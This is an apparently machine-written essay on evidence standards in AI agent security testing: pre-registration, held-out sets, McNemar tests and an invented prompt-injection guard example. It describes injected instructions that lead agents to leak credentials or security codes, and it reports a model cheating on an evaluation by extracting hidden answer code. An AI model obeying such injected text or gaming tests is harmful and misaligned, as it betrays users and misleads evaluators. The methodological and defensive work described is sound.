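# Pre-registration, held-out tests and confirmatory evidence in AI security studies

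## Security tests of AI systems and the two kinds of evidence they yield

A security test of an AI system measures whether an attacker can make the system do something its user or operator does not want, and whether a defense prevents it. The system may be a language model that only produces text. Much recent work instead tests agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, send mail, run programs or move money. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an agent follows. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may look up further material and reason about a plan, and then it writes a tool call, such as a command to open the inbox. Software outside the model carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model reads this result together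 with everything that came before, then writes the next call.

The returned text is the weak point. An agent's designers trust the developer's instructions and the user's request, but a stranger may have written the mail in the inbox. The model receives all three as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the AI system reads, to make it follow the attacker instead of the user. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarize recent bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent can do all of this because it runs with the developer's privileges, and the logs afterwards contain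 only ordinary-looking commands.

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and tool hijacking still dominate research on agent security. Much of that research has not yet passed peer review. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 37 were preprints.

### How one run works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service. Each test case combines a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask how many appointments she has today, while the attacker wants the agent to mail him her security code. The software fills the simulated accounts with harmless dummy data and inserts the attack text in a place that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read while doing the user's task. After the agent finishes,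 a short program checks the final state of the accounts to determine whether the attacker succeeded.

The endpoint is the rule that turns the record of a run into an outcome such as "attack succeeded". Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their endpoints as fixed programs because a second language model, acting as judge, might fall for the same injected text as the agent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under the chosen rule, so the same runs can give different rates under different rules. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists one measure that counts a success if any of several rewritten prompts works, and another that counts a success as soon as a malicious record enters the agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it.

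Evaluations of a defense should also measure whether the agent remains useful, because a guard that blocked every action would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent worthless. AgentDojo therefore also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behavior, and criticizes most published evaluations for omitting the second figure.

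Some tests don't involve a model. A researcher can read the agent's source code, or replace the model with a stub that always returns the same scripted reply and check which command the agent issues. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) separates such results from results of actual execution and treats the levels of evidence as not interchangeable. A real-model run is a single execution in which an AI model makes the decisions. Claims about how an agent behaves under attack rest on these runs.

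The choice of unit of analysis also matters. This is the thing counted as one independent observation, such as a run, a task, an attack family or a model. AgentDojo's first version paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to produce 629 security cases, so many cases share a task or a goal and may fail together. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) adds that if a model always picks its most likely next word, repeating an identical request produces a replay rather than a new observation.

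### A guard for a mail agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent reads a user's mail and handles requests such as "summarize this morning's messages". A developer has written a guard, a program that scans each message before the model sees it and removes passages that resemble instructions. She tests the guard on 40 attack scenarios. Each consists of an inbox, a user request and a message with hidden text that tells the agent to do something forbidden, such as forward a security code to an outside address. She scores the endpoint mechanically, counting an attack as successful if the mail server's log shows the forbidden action by the end of the run.

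She runs every scenario twice, once with the guard off and once with it on, and keeps the model, the inbox, the request, the attack text and all other settings the same. The resulting 80 runs, in 40 pairs, form a matched set, which is a collection of cases run under two or more conditions with everything else held the same. The attack succeeds in 24 of the 40 scenarios (60%) with the guard off and in 6 (15%) with it on.

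Matching rules out the objection that the guard faced easier attacks, because it faced the same ones. But the developer had these 40 scenarios in front of her while she wrote the guard. When an attack got through, she read the log, added a rule and ran the set again.

### What the data could have influenced

People build defenses by looking at failures, and there is nothing improper in that, but it makes the drop from 24 to 6 development evidence. Development evidence consists of results on cases, models or runs that could have influenced the method, the hypothesis or the analysis. Possible influence is enough, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards which log gave the developer which idea. One may call her 40 pairs a development matched set, though this is a description rather than a settled term in the field.

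A held-out set consists of tasks, attacks, models or environments kept out of all development and used only for the final test. For example, a colleague who has never seen the guard could write 40 new scenarios and withhold them until the guard is finished.

Confirmatory evidence comes from a test whose hypothesis, method, sample and decision rule were all fixed before its data could influence them. Suppose the developer freezes the guard and writes down, before anyone runs the new scenarios, that she will call it effective only if it at least halves the number of successful attacks. If she puts this in a dated record with the hypotheses, the design and the planned analysis, she has pre-registered the test. If she instead runs the new scenarios first, then discards five as unrealistic and chooses a measure of success that suits the rest, the test is not confirmatory, even though its data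 were held out.

This problem remains even if the records are perfect. Suppose she kept every log of the first 80 runs and sealed them with a hash, a signature or a trusted timestamp, so that later changes can be detected. Anyone can now check that the counts were 24 and 6. But the guard contains rules written in response to those 40 attacks, so its results on them don't show how well it will handle a new one.

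An author's honesty does not determine which kind of evidence she has. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, point out that researchers can unintentionally fit a hypothesis to results they have already seen, through hindsight and the wish to see their idea confirmed. A scrupulous author and a careless one who tune a guard on the same 40 scenarios both have development evidence, though the scrupulous one will probably disclose it.

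Some recent agent studies explicitly separate development data from confirmatory data. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which examines why security agents fail at long tasks, used a pilot on five random seeds to finish its intervention and plan the sample size. It then ran the confirmatory study on 92 further matched seeds and did not pool the two. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), on access control among several agents, also keeps its development and confirmation samples disjoint.

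An instructive case comes from outside security. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), which examines when one agent can skip another's message, uses "sealed" only for data that nobody touched until the authors evaluated the frozen method, not for a hashed file. An automatic check found that an earlier stage of the project had already used some of the test questions. The authors stopped the run and, before any output existed, downgraded those questions from sealed to held out. The questions themselves were unchanged, but the authors now knew about their earlier use.

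The distinction is much older than AI agents. In medicine, the FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, defines a confirmatory trial as one that is adequately controlled and tests hypotheses stated in advance. In an exploratory trial, the choice of hypothesis may depend on the data, and such a trial cannot by itself prove that a drug works. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wrote about the distinction in 1956, but psychologists adopted it widely only after 2011, when a prominent journal had published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* (Watt and Kennedy, 2015) lists such publications, which used psychology's ordinary methods, among the reasons psychologists came to distrust those methods. *An agenda for purely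 confirmatory research* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2012) proposed reserving the label "confirmatory" for analyses that researchers had registered in advance.

Lange and colleagues apply the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research to studies of methods, a category that includes studies of a mail guard. They class the first evaluation of a new method, in the paper that introduces it, as exploratory. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they argue that most published studies of methods are also exploratory, though some are presented as confirmatory. They also allow for a continuum between the two. That seems right, and it partly answers a complaint in *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* that people often equate stating a hypothesis beforehand with planning the analysis beforehand. A study can do one without the other, so reporting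 which parts the team fixed, and when, is more informative than arguing over the label.

### Four kinds of claim

How much any of this matters depends on what the author of a test wants to assert.

One verified success is enough to show that an attack is possible. If the mail server's log shows that the security code was sent to the attacker's address, and the transcript shows that the injected text, not the user's request, led to it, then the attack can work against this agent in this configuration. This holds even if the attacker discarded 500 other wordings first or tuned the successful one on the same inbox, so pre-registration would add almost nothing. People mostly wanted this kind of evidence from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, before they began using it to estimate success rates.

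A claim that an attack succeeds at a given rate is harder to support. If 24 of 40 attacks succeed, that count describes only those 40 runs, and saying the attack works 60% of the time is an inference about runs nobody has made. To support that inference, the tester has to state the population of runs it covers by specifying the attacks, model, settings and scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by treating the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that the tester has to define first.

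A model's attack success rate can depend heavily on the population of cases tested. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models with byte-identical attack text placed either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Against Gemini-3-Flash, the attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%, respectively, so a single attack success rate would not usefully describe either model.

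To claim that one defense beats another, or that a guard beats no guard, one needs two rates that measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing and that the observed rates measure them validly. Giving attackers unequal numbers of tries violates the first requirement. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries succeeds at least once about 92% of the time, and the difference between 92% and 5% comes from the number of tries, not the defenses.

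A matched set removes problems of this sort within a study, but the ranking may still not hold under other conditions. When Sakib and colleagues moved the attack from tool output to tool description, 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models changed order. The study is a preprint, and a few models account for most of the large gaps. For the median model, testing tool output alone understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. Development evidence also misleads most easily in comparisons, because a developer who tries several variants of a guard and keeps the best will tend to pick one whose result was partly luck.

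Last, someone may claim that a failure does not occur. Suppose the guard had let none of the 40 attacks through. If the runs were independent and drawn from the attacks that matter, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result with a true attack success rate of 7.2% (0.928^40 ≈ 0.05). The attacks must also have reached the model. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which compares single agents with groups of agents, treats a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness only when exposure is high. It counts a run as inconclusive if the agent neither opened the poisoned message nor gave a warning.

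Even full exposure covers only the attacks somebody thought to include, and a real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, one developed against the defense under test using feedback from it. A test can therefore support at most a bounded claim that failures are rarer than a given rate against stated attackers with a stated budget. A developer who wants to claim that the agent cannot leak the code by mail needs an argument from the agent's design, such as its lack of a tool for sending mail.

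## What one development matched set can show

The mail guard's developer ran the same 40 attacks with the guard off and on, so the difficulty of the attacks cannot explain a difference between the results. The remaining explanations are the guard and the model's randomness, since the model can act differently on the same input. If the difference is too large for randomness to explain, the developer can attribute it to the guard, but only for these 40 attacks.

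The runs may differ only in the feature being tested, and a careful tester checks this. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026), a single-author preprint from outside security, compared a coding agent with and without an automatic reminder of its last finding. After adding the reminder code, Renor replayed the agent with the reminder switched off and confirmed that all 33 of its requests to the model were the same as before.

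Even a clean contrast shows only the combined effect of everything in the changed condition. Renor's reminder machinery added about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to every request, which left the agent less room for its work. Any effect on solved tasks would have combined the benefit of the reminder with the harm from the lost room. Similarly, a mail guard might stop an attack because it detects the hidden instruction, or because it removes so much of the message that the agent stops working on the task.

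### Counting the pairs that changed

Take a guard with a more modest effect than the one in the earlier example. The numbers are again invented. Attacks succeed in 20 of 40 scenarios with the guard off and in 12 of 40 with it on. Sorted by pair, the results look like this:

| | Guard on: attack succeeds | Guard on: attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard off: attack succeeds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
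| Guard off: attack fails | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

In 28 scenarios the outcome was the same with the guard on and off, so they do not favor either condition. In the other 12, called discordant pairs, ten attacks succeeded only with the guard off and two only with it on. If the guard had no effect, the model's randomness would have produced all 12, and each attack would have been equally likely to succeed only with the guard off or only with it on.

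The exact McNemar test uses only these pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out the calculation, which amounts to tossing a fair coin once for each discordant pair. The chance that 12 tosses give two heads or fewer is

(1 + 12 + 66) / 2^12 = 79 / 4096 ≈ 0.019.

Doubling this, because a split of 2 to 10 would have been just as surprising, gives p = 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard test that treated the runs as two unrelated groups of 40 would give about 0.07, because it would count the differences between scenarios as noise.

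The exact test is conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 situations where the two conditions were truly equal, and the average was 2.0%, although the nominal rate was 5%. They recommend the mid-p test, a variant that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For the mail guard this gives 0.039 − 0.016 ≈ 0.022. Security researchers still use the exact test, for example in *ASPI* (2026), a study of whether agents that ask their users for clarification become easier to attack.

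A p-value of 0.039 means that a useless guard would produce a split at least this lopsided about 4% of the time, not that this guard has a 4% chance of being useless. The best estimate of its effect is a drop of 20 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 36 points. The result also depends on very few cases. If rechecking the logs turned one of the ten favorable pairs into a tie, the split would be 9 to 2 and p would rise to 0.065.

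Small sets exaggerate the effects that pass the test. In a set of 40 pairs with 12 discordant, a split of 9 to 3 is a drop of 15 points and gives p = 0.15, so only an observed drop of 20 points or more counts as significant. A guard with a true effect of 10 points could pass only if chance made the observed effect at least twice as large. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that the exact test typically needed 49 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points, and 113 pairs for 15 points. They warn against planning a study from these averages, since the number depends heavily on the underlying rates, but 40 pairs is clearly few for a moderate effect.

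The coin-toss argument also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the developer had made her 40 scenarios by rewording eight basic attacks, a single rule in the guard could flip five pairs at once, and the p-value would be too small. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026), on detecting face photos that blend two people, also has grouped pairs, three for each of its 40 test subjects. Its main analysis therefore resamples whole subjects, and it reports McNemar tests that treat pairs individually only as a supplement.

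### The best of ten useless guards

All of this assumes that the developer tested one guard. Suppose instead that she wrote ten versions, ran each on the 40 scenarios and reported only the best. Suppose also that none of the versions has any effect, so every attack still succeeds with a probability of 50%.

Some guards have no measurable effect. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on a summarization task containing an injected command, with and without a protective instruction in the prompt. The injection worked in 20 of 144 runs without the instruction and in 18 of 144 with it (p = 0.86). The study's earlier simulation had assumed the instruction would have a strong effect. The study does not extend the result to stronger models.

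Each of the ten useless mail guards would let through 20 of the 40 attacks on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2. The lowest of ten such counts is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, at 20 − 4.9, or about 15. The developer could then report in good faith that her chosen guard had cut attack success from 50% to 38%. The chance that at least one of the ten would let through 12 attacks or fewer, as the guard in the table did, is about 8%. On 40 fresh scenarios, the chosen guard should let through about 20 attacks, because its low count was due to chance.

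Significance tests have the same problem. If each of ten useless guards has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. The actual figure could be lower here, because the exact McNemar test has a false-positive rate below 5% and the tests are not independent when all ten guards are compared with the same guard-off runs. Still, someone who reads only about the winning guard will interpret its p-value as if no other guards had been tested.

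The estimate of 15 also assumes that attacks have the same chance of success in every scenario. In practice some attacks nearly always work and others nearly never do, so repeated runs vary less. When Renor ran the unmodified coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks, the outcome changed on nine. With that much variation, the best of ten useless guards would let through about 17 attacks instead of 15.

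Luck can make the chosen guard look good, and so can rules that happen to fit these 40 attacks. Running the same scenarios again would reveal luck, because a lucky guard's count would move back toward 20, but a guard fitted to these attacks would keep scoring well until it was tested on new ones.

A researcher who discloses how many attempts were made can correct for part of this. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) measured how a malicious model affects a team of AI agents writing code. It compared pass or fail on the same 164 programming problems, using ten McNemar tests for each style of prompting. It adjusted the results with the Holm–Bonferroni method, under which the smallest of ten p-values must fall below 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. Before correction, one comparison suggested that a team did better with the saboteur than without (p = 0.021), but a series of tests can be expected to produce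 an odd result like this now and then. The mail guard's p-value of 0.039 would miss the 0.005 threshold if it were the smallest of ten. The correction requires an honest count of the attempts, and it accounts for chance but not for rules written for particular attacks.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe testing various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising as a form of HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write that comparisons in a paper that introduces a method usually favor that method. They don't attribute this to deliberate misconduct. Authors know their own method better than its competitors, and may test it on few datasets or on ones that suit it.

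### Forking paths

A researcher can end up with a selected result without comparing ten guards. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a study involves many defensible choices and the data influence which ones the researcher makes. Even a researcher who runs a single analysis has this problem if different data would have led her to a different analysis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists more than thirty such choices. Most of them also arise in security tests.

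The system under test involves several choices, including the prompt wording, the model and the temperature. In an experiment with a protective prompt, the wording is part of the treatment, and people usually revise it after seeing what the model does. The choice of model can determine whether a study finds an effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two versions of the same attack prompts, called text and decoy, against one defense. When the attacks were written as code, successes against gpt-4o-mini fell from 54 of 100 to 1 between the versions. Neither version succeeded against claude-sonnet-4-6, so a study of that model alone would have found no difference. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, has no single correct value. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps it at 0.8, the default in the software it uses, and deliberately avoids relying on a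 setting that removes the randomness.

Selective retries can make a useless guard look effective. Suppose the developer repeats guard-on runs in which the attack succeeded if they look odd to her. If she repeats every successful attack once and keeps the second result, the attack success rate with a useless guard drops from 50% to 25%, because an attack now has to succeed twice to count. She could avoid this by repeating guard-off runs under the same rule.

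The number of times an attacker can retry also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares methods of getting a model to break its safety rules. One method originally asked for a single answer to each attack prompt, while another ran five searches of up to five rounds each. A follow-up experiment limits both to five candidate responses per goal, but it also cuts the second method to one search, so it cannot isolate the effect of the response limit.

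In many studies, a second language model judges whether each run's output counts as a success or a failure, and the instructions it gets are another choice the researchers make. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the judge's prompt and found that wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect of the mail guard.

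The errors may also favor one side. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model judges against 6,442 human-verified outputs from attacked models and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They tended to overstate attack success, so an attack can appear stronger simply because the judge wrongly counts its outputs as successes. The mail guard's developer avoids this by reading the outcome from the server log.

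Excluding just a few cases can change a study's conclusion. If the developer looks at the two scenarios in which the attack succeeded only with the guard on, decides that both are unrealistic and drops them, the split becomes 10 to 0 and p falls from 0.039 to 0.002. The scenarios may be unrealistic, but she examined them because of their results. An exclusion rule can also depend on the agent's own behavior. For some comparisons, *ASPI* uses only the examples in which the agent asked the user a question. That suits a study of clarification, but each model may then have a different sample.

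The choice of endpoint can change which guard ranks best. *CT0* (2026) tested three guards on AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank described earlier, using 32 tasks and two fixed injection attacks. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. A guard called S1 cut the attacker's successes to 4 but also cut the completed ordinary tasks to 13. With a second guard, S2, the attacker succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. The third guard, a fixed filter that matches text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked episodes, compared with 42 without a guard. The filter ranks best on attack success alone, but S2 would probably rank best if useful work also counted.

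An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can change a headline number. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

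METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. Because the rule was already in place, METR did not pick 11.3 after seeing the alternatives. An evaluator without such a rule could have published any of the three and defended the choice.

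Vaccaro varied several choices at once in a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. She asked language models for estimates and tested every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate toward itself. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Hers ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

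A researcher could therefore choose among these combinations to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring. She could support the claim with three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether models really anchor. The range also overstates how much the choice of analysis alone can change a result, because models and questions may truly differ in how much anchoring they show, and the extremes of 2,430 noisy numbers will be far apart anyway. Still, a paper that reports only one specification can mislead readers who take it for the general case.

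Other fields have flexibility too, but using it takes more time and money. A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people. Another configuration of an agent experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, as Vaccaro points out, and the published paper shows no trace of the abandoned ones. Releasing the code does not help, since it reproduces only the configuration the author kept. Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

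### What a development set is good for

The same 40 pairs are valuable for other purposes, and for some of them tuning does no harm.

One use of a development matched set is finding faults. The logs from the two scenarios in which the attack succeeded only with the guard on are worth reading closely. Those successes may be noise, or the guard may have deleted a sentence that would have made the agent suspicious. Reading a single log can settle this without any statistics.

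Trial runs also expose faults in the test itself. Renor's early checks found a path error that made the agent's memory show as unavailable and would have mixed notes between tasks running at the same time. They also showed that the agent never wrote any notes. Without these checks, Renor would have compared an empty memory with no memory, and the numbers would have looked plausible.

The set can also prove that an attack is possible, as it does for each of the 12 that got past the mail guard. A failed attack does not prove that the attack is impossible. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents by attacking them, points out that one adversarial prompt cannot determine whether a model withstands a large family of variations.

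Development runs are good for estimating variance, which a researcher needs to plan a larger test. Renor's two identical passes over 48 tasks implied a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points for a paired difference. An effect would need to be about 18 points for a test with 48 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Renor's results were smaller. The reminder seemed to help by 8.3 points on the first 48 pairs and to hurt by 10.0 points on 50 new pairs, and neither difference was significant.

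Last, the developer can use the data to form a hypothesis. She might notice that most of the attacks her guard stopped were hidden in long messages, and predict that the guard works mainly on those. She cannot test the prediction on the 40 scenarios it came from, but she can use them to decide which new scenarios to write. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study on recognizing cyber-attacks in water networks, applies this approach in rounds. Each round has a new test set, which the analysis script examines exactly once and which then becomes development data for later rounds. One design for combining several screening steps came from the second round's data and was then tested on the third's.

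### When a large effect is enough

Someone could object that these warnings apply only to borderline results. On this view, a p-value of 0.039 may come from a search, but a second test is unnecessary if a guard cuts successful attacks from 20 to 0.

The objection is right that luck is an unlikely explanation. With 20 discordant pairs all on one side, p is 2 / 2^20, or about 0.000002. If 1,000 useless guards were tested, the chance that at least one would produce such a result is only about 0.2%. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the most statistically significant drop was from 68 successes in 100 to 5, with p = 4 × 10^−18, and no realistic number of attempts could produce that by chance.

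But a low p-value does not rule out fitting. A guard that only deleted exact copies of the 40 injected passages would cut successes from 20 to 0 with the same p-value of 0.000002, and every rerun of the set would give the same result. It would do nothing against a newly worded attack. Few people would build such a guard on purpose, but a guard that gains a rule after every failure can come close to it.

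A larger development set does not solve this either. *DraftFM* (Ward, 2026), a single-author preprint about predicting players' choices in a card game, compared three sizes of a model on the same 12.6 million choices from three card sets that the models had not been trained on. Chance hardly matters with so much data. Ward still labels every result on those card sets as development evidence that "reads optimistic", because he used them to choose the model size. The bias from that one decision is probably slight, since the average accuracies of the three sizes differed by only 0.21 percentage points. The label is still correct, and readers can use the spread to judge how much the bias matters.

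A large effect is therefore stronger evidence when the author had less opportunity to fit the changed condition to the cases. A developer who switches on a finished guard that someone else wrote without seeing her scenarios has had little opportunity to do so. If successful attacks then fall from 20 to 0, she has good reason to expect a substantial effect on similar attacks, even without a formal confirmatory test. The same holds if she removes the agent's tool for sending mail, because attacks nobody has written yet couldn't use that tool either. If she claims only that the guard stopped these 40 attacks in these runs, she needs no evidence beyond the matched set.

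In the remaining cases, confirming a large effect takes few new tests. Suppose the developer's much-revised guard blocks all 40 attacks, and a colleague writes ten new ones of the same kind. If the guard were useless against new attacks and each still had a 50% chance of success, the probability that all ten would fail would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

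## How pre-registration fixes a test before the data exist

Ten new attacks can confirm a large effect only if the developer has already decided how to run them and interpret the results. Otherwise, she can look at the results and then drop an attack that succeeded, repeat a run that looks odd or switch to a more favorable measure. Pre-registration fixes these choices in a dated record before any data exist.

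*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers pre-register a study. They enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a timestamp. They may keep the plan private until they publish. They then follow it as closely as they can and list every change, with the reason for it, in their final report.

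### A registration for the mail guard

The guard reduced successful attacks from 20 to 12 in 40 development scenarios. Its developer now freezes it and asks a colleague who has never seen it to write new scenarios. Before anyone runs them, the developer files the following plan. Its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer injected messages lead the agent to a forbidden action with this version of the guard than without it. |
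| Threat model | An outsider can send the user one email. He cannot see the guard, change the agent's instructions or try again. |
| System | One model, named by its dated identifier; temperature 0.7; at most 15 tool calls per run; guard and all prompts attached word for word. |
| Attacks | 120 new scenarios, each with a different attack and a single attempt. |
| Endpoint | The mail server's log shows the forbidden action by the end of the run. |
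| Unit of analysis | The scenario, run once with the guard off and once with it on. |
| Sample size | 120 pairs. |
| Exclusions | If a software fault stops either run before the agent opens the inbox, repeat both runs once. If it happens again, drop the pair. |
| Stopping rule | Run all pairs in random order and look at no outcomes until the end. With fewer than 110 usable pairs, the test is inconclusive. |
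| Primary test | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, threshold 0.05. |
| Secondary outcome | Share of user requests completed, reported whatever it turns out to be. |
| Result that defeats the claim | Attacks succeed at least as often with the guard on as with it off. Any other non-significant result is inconclusive. |
| Pilot history | 14 versions of the guard, tried on 40 earlier scenarios with the same model. |

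A claim has to be specific enough to fail. "The guard makes the agent safer" could fit almost any result, because the developer could decide afterwards what "safer" means. Lange and colleagues ask researchers to define phrases such as "performs better" in advance and to specify the setting in which the claim should hold. In this plan, the threat model specifies the setting. A good result would support a claim about outsiders who send one message blindly, but not about attackers who study the guard and try again.

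The system entry follows Vaccaro's proposed template for experiments with AI agents. She asks for the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the limits on length, time and retries, and the exact text of every prompt. Researchers who use a hosted model should add the access date, because a provider can change a model without renaming it.

Models on a researcher's own machine can change too. While Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) were comparing several models for *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, the program that served the models automatically converted two of them to new files. In those runs, the first requests went to the old file and the rest went to the new one. Ghifiardi and Rachman now label the affected results exploratory.

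The development set suggested a drop of 20 percentage points, but luck probably inflated that figure because the developer picked this guard from 14 versions. She therefore bases the sample size on a true drop of 15 points. If about 30% of pairs are discordant, as in development, 120 pairs give her roughly an 80% chance of a significant result. Each scenario has its own attack, to keep the pairs independent.

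The exclusion rule covers only faults that occur before the agent opens the inbox, so the outcome of an attack cannot affect which runs are excluded. The stopping rule keeps the developer from checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. Suppose she tested at the 5% level after 40, 80 and 120 pairs and stopped at the first significant result. With a test whose false-positive rate is exactly 5%, a useless guard would pass about 11% of the time.

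She also has to distinguish a failed claim from an inconclusive result. If attacks succeed equally often with the guard on and off, a rough 95% interval for the drop in success rate runs from −10 to +10 points. That rules out the 15-point drop she hoped for, though not a small benefit, and she has agreed to withdraw the claim in that case. If the observed drop is 5 points, the true drop could be almost 15, so she would call the result inconclusive.

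Vaccaro's template is distinctive in including a pilot history, in which researchers list the prompts and models they tried and state whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that happened to produce the expected result, though trying that many is not necessarily wrong.

How much this matters depends on the new data. The developer's 14 versions do not raise the false-positive rate of her test, because she finished them before the 120 scenarios existed. A researcher might instead try 15 prompts on a fixed set of questions, register the one that worked and put the same questions to the same model again. The result would probably recur, but it would be weak evidence about any other prompt.

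For studies that compare several prompts or models, Vaccaro's template also has researchers list all of them beforehand and report every result. Reporting results for all three models named in advance provides stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked. If a language model scores the outputs, the plan should include its version and instructions.

A study may also proceed in stages if the researchers fix the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, they could register that they will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. Finally, the researchers attest that they have not started collecting data.

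### How the practice reached machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help recruit participants for clinical trials. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces pre-registration in today's sense to parapsychology. Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology, introduced it in 1974 at a new journal he edited. He wanted experimenters to state their problem, hypotheses and design before they began.

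Pre-registration reached machine learning much later. ICCV, a computer vision conference, hosted a workshop on it in 2019, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted one in 2021. Søgaard and colleagues saw no change in practice by 2023. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of natural language processing papers and found four that mentioned pre-registration. They wrote questions for researchers to answer when pre-registering such studies and recommended registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are.

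In 2024, Herrmann and colleagues counted pre-registration among several encouraging developments but did not think such changes would be enough. They argued that most empirical machine learning research is exploratory, but that researchers present it as confirmatory because they are unaware of the difference.

### Ordinary advice that weakens encryption

By 2026 some preprints on AI security were reporting registered tests. One of the more detailed is the single-author preprint *Nothing Breaks* (Han, September 2026). Han tested whether ordinary engineering advice could lead an agent that maintains servers to weaken a server's encryption.

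When a user logs in to a remote server, the two computers first agree on a method for creating a shared secret key. Future quantum computers may break the older methods, so someone who records the traffic today could read it later. Newer servers therefore offer a hybrid, which combines an older method with one designed to resist quantum computers. If an agent deletes the hybrid from the server's settings, the server still starts and users can still connect, so nothing alerts the owner.

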